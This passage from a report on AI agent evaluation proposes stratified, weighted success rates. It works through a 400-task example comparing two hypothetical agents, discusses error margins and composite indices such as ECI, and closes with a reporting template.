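The rule also doesn't cover an adversary who sends requests unlike those in the test. Three thousand refusals in a row can show that a model rarely fails on requests drawn from the same source, which is valuable evidence about ordinary use, but they don't measure how often it fails on a different kind of request that an attacker might find.

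## Weighting an agent evaluation step by step

An evaluator planning a new test can account for the task mix before running it, which is easier than correcting a published rate afterwards. The following procedure is this report's own proposal, not an established standard, although most of its parts come from existing methods.

1. Name the question that the rate has to answer, and for whom.
2. Sort the tasks into strata by difficulty and novelty.
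3. Choose a reference mix, which sets each stratum's share of the final rate.
4. Decide how much the copies within a task family count.
5. Run every system on the same tasks, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts.
6. Calculate the rate in each stratum, the weighted rate and an interval.
7. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable weights.
8. Publish the results in enough detail for readers to apply their own weights.

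The evaluator should settle the first four steps before seeing any results.

In step 2, tasks at many levels of difficulty can distinguish a wide range of systems. But *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that if the number of tasks is fixed, this leaves few at each level, so the results are noisy. Splitting 400 tasks into three bands of difficulty and two of novelty gives six strata with an average of 67 tasks each. Dividing each stratum into ten subjects would leave about seven tasks in each, and a success rate of 50% on seven tasks has a standard error of 19 percentage points.

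If the evaluator measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, 30 minutes is a better upper limit than ten for the lowest band because of the flat stretch in METR's data.

### The formula

The final rate is

weighted rate = sum over strata of (reference share × family-weighted success rate)

This is direct standardisation with an adjustment for near-copies. Within each stratum,

family-weighted success rate = sum of (y / m^γ) ÷ sum of (1 / m^γ)

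Both sums cover every task in the stratum. For each task, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or the average if the system attempted the task several times, and m is the number of tasks in the stratum from the same family. The evaluator chooses the family exponent γ. A value of 0 counts every task equally, 1 counts every family equally, and METR uses one half as a compromise.

The exponent matters when families differ in size. Suppose an agent solves 45 of the 60 tasks in a stratum: all 40 tasks in one family, and one of the four tasks in each of five other families. The stratum's rate is 75% with an exponent of 0, 54% with 0.5 and 38% with 1.

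If all the families in a stratum are the same size, the exponent has no effect on the stratum's rate. The exponent never changes the shares of the strata, which come only from the reference mix.

### A test with 400 tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent, G, on 400 tasks. Short tasks take a person 0.1 hours (six minutes), medium ones take an hour and long ones take six hours. Repeated tasks belong to families and resemble work that G has done before, while each new task is the only one of its kind. The last five columns show each stratum's share of the rate under different weights, and the bottom row shows the resulting rates.

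| Stratum | Tasks | Families | Solved | Plain | Deployment mix | Equal families | New only, bands equal | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, repeated | 200 | 10 | 95% | 50% | 30% | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| Short, new | 60 | 60 | 85% | 15% | 20% | 43% | 33% | 2% |
| Medium, repeated | 60 | 6 | 75% | 15% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Medium, new | 40 | 40 | 50% | 10% | 15% | 29% | 33% | 11% |
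| Long, repeated | 20 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| Long, new | 20 | 20 | 20% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| **Rate for G** | 400 | 140 | | **80%** | **71%** | **65%** | **52%** | **47%** |

The plain rate is high because half of the tasks are short and repeated, and G solves nearly all of those. The deployment mix comes from a company that is considering G. Weighting G's results by this mix gives 0.30 × 95% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.15 × 75% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.10 × 20% = 71%.

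For the equal-families column, each stratum's weight is its share of the 140 families, and each family has its stratum's success rate. For human hours, the weight is the stratum's share of total hours, calculated by multiplying its number of tasks by the hours each would take a person. The 40 long tasks account for 240 of the 366 hours.

### Matching the weights to the question

Nguyen and Fithian describe choosing weights as choosing which distribution of problems to average over. Each of G's five rates is correct for some distribution, so the evaluator has to decide which distribution the reader cares about.

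A company that wants to know how much of its present work G would automate should use the deployment mix, taken from a log of every task it receives. Repeated tasks then count in full, with an exponent of 0. If 3,000 of the company's 10,000 tasks a month are short and repeated, G completes about 2,850 of them, and each saves someone six minutes even if the company learns nothing new about G from it. If one template makes up most of the company's short repeated tasks, that template should get the same share of the weight in that stratum's rate.

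Repeated tasks should count for little in a measure of what G can do, because once G has solved 19 versions of a form-filling task, a twentieth success adds almost no evidence about its abilities. The equal-families rate of 65% is closer to the share of task types G can handle. For a company whose work is mostly unfamiliar, the 52% rate for new tasks is more relevant.

Giving the three difficulty bands equal weight is only a convention, because no log can provide a reference mix for "what the system can do". If long tasks get half the weight and the other two bands a quarter each, G's rate on new tasks falls from 52% to 44%. An evaluator who reports a weighted rate should also report the rate for each band.

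Hours are the right unit for labour saved, but the 47% is a share of the hours in the test, and the company's hours are divided differently among tasks. Applying the human times to the deployment mix gives 42%. This excludes the time people spend checking G's work. If checking takes a tenth of the time each task would take by hand, the net saving is 32%.

### Extra points for hard tasks

Some evaluators give more points for harder tasks, for example one for a short task, three for a medium one and ten for a long one. With these points, G gets 576 of a possible 960 on the 400 tasks, or 60%.

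Each stratum's share of the points score still depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains, so this isn't standardisation. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 long new tasks and G solves 20% of them, the same share as before. Its points score falls to 53%, although G hasn't changed. The standardised rate stays at 71%, because the long new tasks still have 10% of the weight.

Scoring by points can also let a few noisy results decide a comparison. Solving three extra long tasks earns as many points as solving 30 extra short ones. If two agents each have a 20% chance of solving each of the 20 new long tasks, and their results are independent, the number of long tasks they solve will differ by at least three about a third of the time. Chance alone could therefore outweigh a real difference of 30 short tasks.

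Measuring ability doesn't require extra points for harder tasks either. In the Rasch model described earlier, two systems that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they solved. Some versions of item response theory give tasks different weights, but these depend on a task's discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones), not its difficulty.

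A standardised rate can also be noisy if it gives a large weight to a stratum with few tasks. Weighting by hours makes one long task count as much as 60 short ones. This is justified because the long task represents 60 times as much labour as a short one, but the evaluator needs more long tasks to measure the rate precisely.

### Intervals and empty strata

Because the strata contain different tasks, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the weighted rate is

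√(sum over strata of (reference share² × standard error²))

Each stratum's standard error has to account for the correlation between results in the same family. If that correlation is 0.5, G's rates have these 95% margins of error.

| Weights | Rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | ±7 points |
| Deployment mix | 71% | ±7 points |
| Equal families | 65% | ±7 points |
| New only, bands equal | 52% | ±8 points |
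| Human hours | 47% | ±14 points |

If the evaluator treated the tasks as independent, the margin for the deployment mix would be ±4.5 points, which is too narrow. About three quarters of the variance in the hours rate comes from the long repeated tasks, which belong to only four families. Four families are too few for a reliable interval, so even the 14-point margin is rough.

By the same calculation, cutting the short repeated tasks from 200 to 100, while keeping all ten families, would raise the standard error in that stratum only from 5.0 to 5.1 points. The money saved would be much better spent on adding families of long tasks.

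Results from a very small stratum can be misleading. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's first set of tasks had only six that took people two to four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that this may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. With no successes in six independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 39%. When a system solves all or none of the tasks in a stratum, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so an evaluator needs an exact interval instead.

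If a stratum is empty, the evaluator can still calculate bounds on the deployment rate. Suppose the test had no long new tasks. The other five strata contribute 69 points to the deployment rate, and the missing stratum could add 0 to 10, so the rate lies between 69% and 79%, before sampling error. If new tasks are no easier for G than repeated ones of the same length, G's rate on long new tasks is at most 50%, which lowers the upper bound to 74%.

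Dropping the empty stratum and rescaling the other shares to 100% would instead give 77%, on the assumption that G would do as well on long new tasks as on the rest.

### Whether the ranking survives other weights

Suppose the evaluator also runs agent H on the 400 tasks. H solves 90% of the short repeated tasks, 70% of the medium repeated ones, 60% of the medium new ones and 35% of the long new ones. It matches G in the other two strata.

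| Weights | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Deployment mix | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Equal families | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| New only, bands equal | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| Human hours | 47.3% | 52.2% |

Small errors in the estimated task shares could reverse H's lead on the deployment mix. If the company has four percentage points more short repeated tasks than it thought and four points fewer long new ones, G moves slightly ahead. If every share could be wrong by up to five points, the result ranges from a 2.5-point lead for H to a 1.0-point lead for G. The company should treat the agents as tied for its present work and choose on price or reliability.

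H's lead on new tasks doesn't depend on the weights, since H does at least as well as G in all three bands, but chance could still explain it. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator should calculate the interval from the difference on each task. The margin of error on H's 8-point lead is about 6 points if H solved every new task that G solved and seven more, but about 12 points if their successes were unrelated. The evaluator can't tell which case holds from the six success rates alone, which is another reason to publish results for each task.

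The evaluator should also vary the other choices, including the family exponent, the boundaries between bands and the assumed human times. Nguyen and Fithian compared their two statistical models with a standard one, using four measures of fit and all three family weightings. Both did better than the standard model in all twelve combinations, so that finding doesn't depend on how the families are weighted.

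Not all conclusions from the same data hold up under such checks. ErnestScribbler tried variations that hardly changed the doubling time of METR's time horizons, but found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### Existing composite measures

Several organisations already combine many tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

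expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks. C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply the score rises around that difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

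ECI assigns each model the capability score that best fits its results on whichever benchmarks it was tested on, without using a reference mix of tasks. A model's score therefore doesn't drop just because it was tested on harder benchmarks. ECI can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which direct standardisation can't do.

The comparison depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the ECI on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. But it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding and overestimated several Claude models on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even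 if it is very capable in its own field. A buyer of support agents therefore shouldn't choose by ECI.

Epoch AI partly addresses this problem by publishing separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. Epoch's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

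The index also depends on which results it uses. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, notes that ECI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. The highest score is suitable for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it may overstate the performance an ordinary user gets.

The company Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, with 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anyone can see and dispute these weights, but they don't describe any particular user's work.

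The weights also give some tasks much more influence than others. CritPt, a set of 40 hard physics problems, has 10% of the weight, while AutomationBench-AA, with 657 business workflows, has 5%. One physics problem therefore counts as much as 33 workflows. The three tests with the fewest tasks (40, 66 and 70) make up 35% of the index. If a model's true success rate on each of these tests were 50% and it got the same result each time it repeated a task, the choice of tasks in those three tests alone would give the index a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The margin for the difference between two models would usually be smaller than if their errors were independent, because both models take the same tests.

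Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* comes closest to the procedure proposed here. It weights mostly the same tests differently for each profession, according to how often each capability appears in that profession's real tasks. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the law index, so a 20-point gain on that test adds 7 points to the first and 1 point to the second. The method matches the weights to the question being asked, but it doesn't separate new tasks from familiar ones.

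Different broad indices usually produce similar rankings. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agents' results on many benchmarks, fitted a Rasch model to its own data, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI across 74 models. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, an index adapted from ECI ranked the agents almost identically to the plain pass rate. Any sensible composite can probably separate a strong model from a weak one. But two indices with a correlation of 0.84 can still rank many closely matched models in a different order, and buyers usually choose between close competitors.

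### Arbitrary weights, single numbers and stale strata

A plain average also depends on a choice of weights. In the 400-task test, it gives half the total weight to ten families of short repeated tasks, perhaps because those tasks were easy to collect. Weights based on the deployment mix are less arbitrary, because anyone with the company's log can check them.

The objection has more force when the question is about general ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Epoch AI says that ECI is linear and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this is true only if the statistical model behind ECI is right.

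A standardised rate doesn't need such a scale, because each percentage point is 1% of the reference tasks. For the same reason, the rate can't show whether moving from 80% to 90% is as big an advance as moving from 50% to 60%. Someone who wants to know whether AI progress is accelerating needs a scale like ECI and has to accept its assumptions.

Another objection is that managers and regulators need one number. *Can Science and Technology Capacity be Measured?* (2015), which presents an index for ranking countries, makes the same point about policymakers. It published the data and method so that others could revise the index. AI evaluators can similarly choose one main rate in advance and report the rate for each stratum beneath it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest publishing a model's accuracy alongside a score for how evenly it performs across subjects. That score would warn readers about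 uneven results, but the separate rates also show where the model is weak. For severe harms, a limit for each stratum is safer than any single average.

Strata also become outdated as systems improve. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. At that pace, the length grows eightfold in a year. If a model solves half of its six-hour tasks now, its successor a year later would solve half of its 48-hour tasks. Most of G's strata would then contain only tasks that every new system solves.

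Evaluators sometimes keep using a test after it stops distinguishing between models. Jiang and colleagues report that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a safety test, could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

One remedy is to remove the tasks that have become too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) drops each task that the three strongest reference models all solve and estimates capability from the rest. This suits a comparison of strong models, although it puts the three reference models at a disadvantage because a task remains only if at least one of them fails it. Removing easy tasks would be a mistake when calculating an automation rate. Dropping the short repeated tasks would lower G's deployment rate from 71% to 61%, even though the company still has those tasks and G still does them.

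The better remedy for an automation rate is to update the reference mix regularly and keep the old series for comparison. For a rate meant to measure ability, the evaluator has to add harder tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For one model, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

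When the tasks change, the evaluator should run at least a few systems on both the old and new sets. If system G scores 71% on the old set and 58% on the new one, the 13-point drop comes from the tasks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the quality-adjusted price of AI services, takes a similar approach. It first fits its scale to ten "anchor" benchmarks that connect older and newer models and still distinguish recent models from one another.

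Novelty labels go out of date faster than difficulty labels. A task that was new to G may be in the training data of next year's agent. The evaluator should therefore regularly replace the tasks labeled new.

### A one-page reporting template

*ECBD* (2024) is a worksheet for designing language benchmarks. Test makers use it to define the capability they want to measure and justify its connection to the test's intended use. The template below records the same kind of information about a published rate, with entries for agent G in the last column.

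| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will use the rate, and for what decision | What share of the company's present tasks would G complete alone? |
| System | Version, tools, budget and attempts | G, version 2; company software; $5 per task; one attempt |
| Tasks | Number, source, dates and who chose them | 400 from September's log; an outside reviewer chose them |
| Omissions | Exclusions and unclear outcomes, with reasons | None |
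| Success | The rule, the judge and the judge's error rates | Staff accept the work unchanged; a second reviewer agreed in 96% of cases |
| Strata | Definitions, and who assigned the labels | Under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 3 hours, over 3 hours; repeated or new; labellers didn't see outcomes |
| Reference mix | Shares, source and the date of the decision | 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10%, from 10,000 logged tasks; fixed before testing |
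| Family exponent | 0, one half or 1, with the reason | 0, because copies are real work |
| Main result | Weighted rate, 95% interval and plain rate | 71% (64–78%); plain rate 80% |
| Results by stratum | Successes, tasks and families | 190 of 200 (10 families); 51 of 60 (60); 45 of 60 (6); 20 of 40 (40); 10 of 20 (4); 4 of 20 (20) |
| Other weights | At least two reasonable alternatives | Equal families 65%; human hours in the company's mix 42% |
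| Comparison | Whether the ranking survives other weights | H scores 72%; a four-point shift in the mix reverses the order |
| Weak points | Empty or thin strata | Only four families of long repeated tasks |
| Interests | Who paid, and who could gain from the result | The company paid; G's vendor had no role |
| Data | Where to find each task's stratum, family and outcome | A file on the company's website, without customers' messages |
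| Review date | When the mix and the novelty labels need checking | In six months, or when either agent changes |
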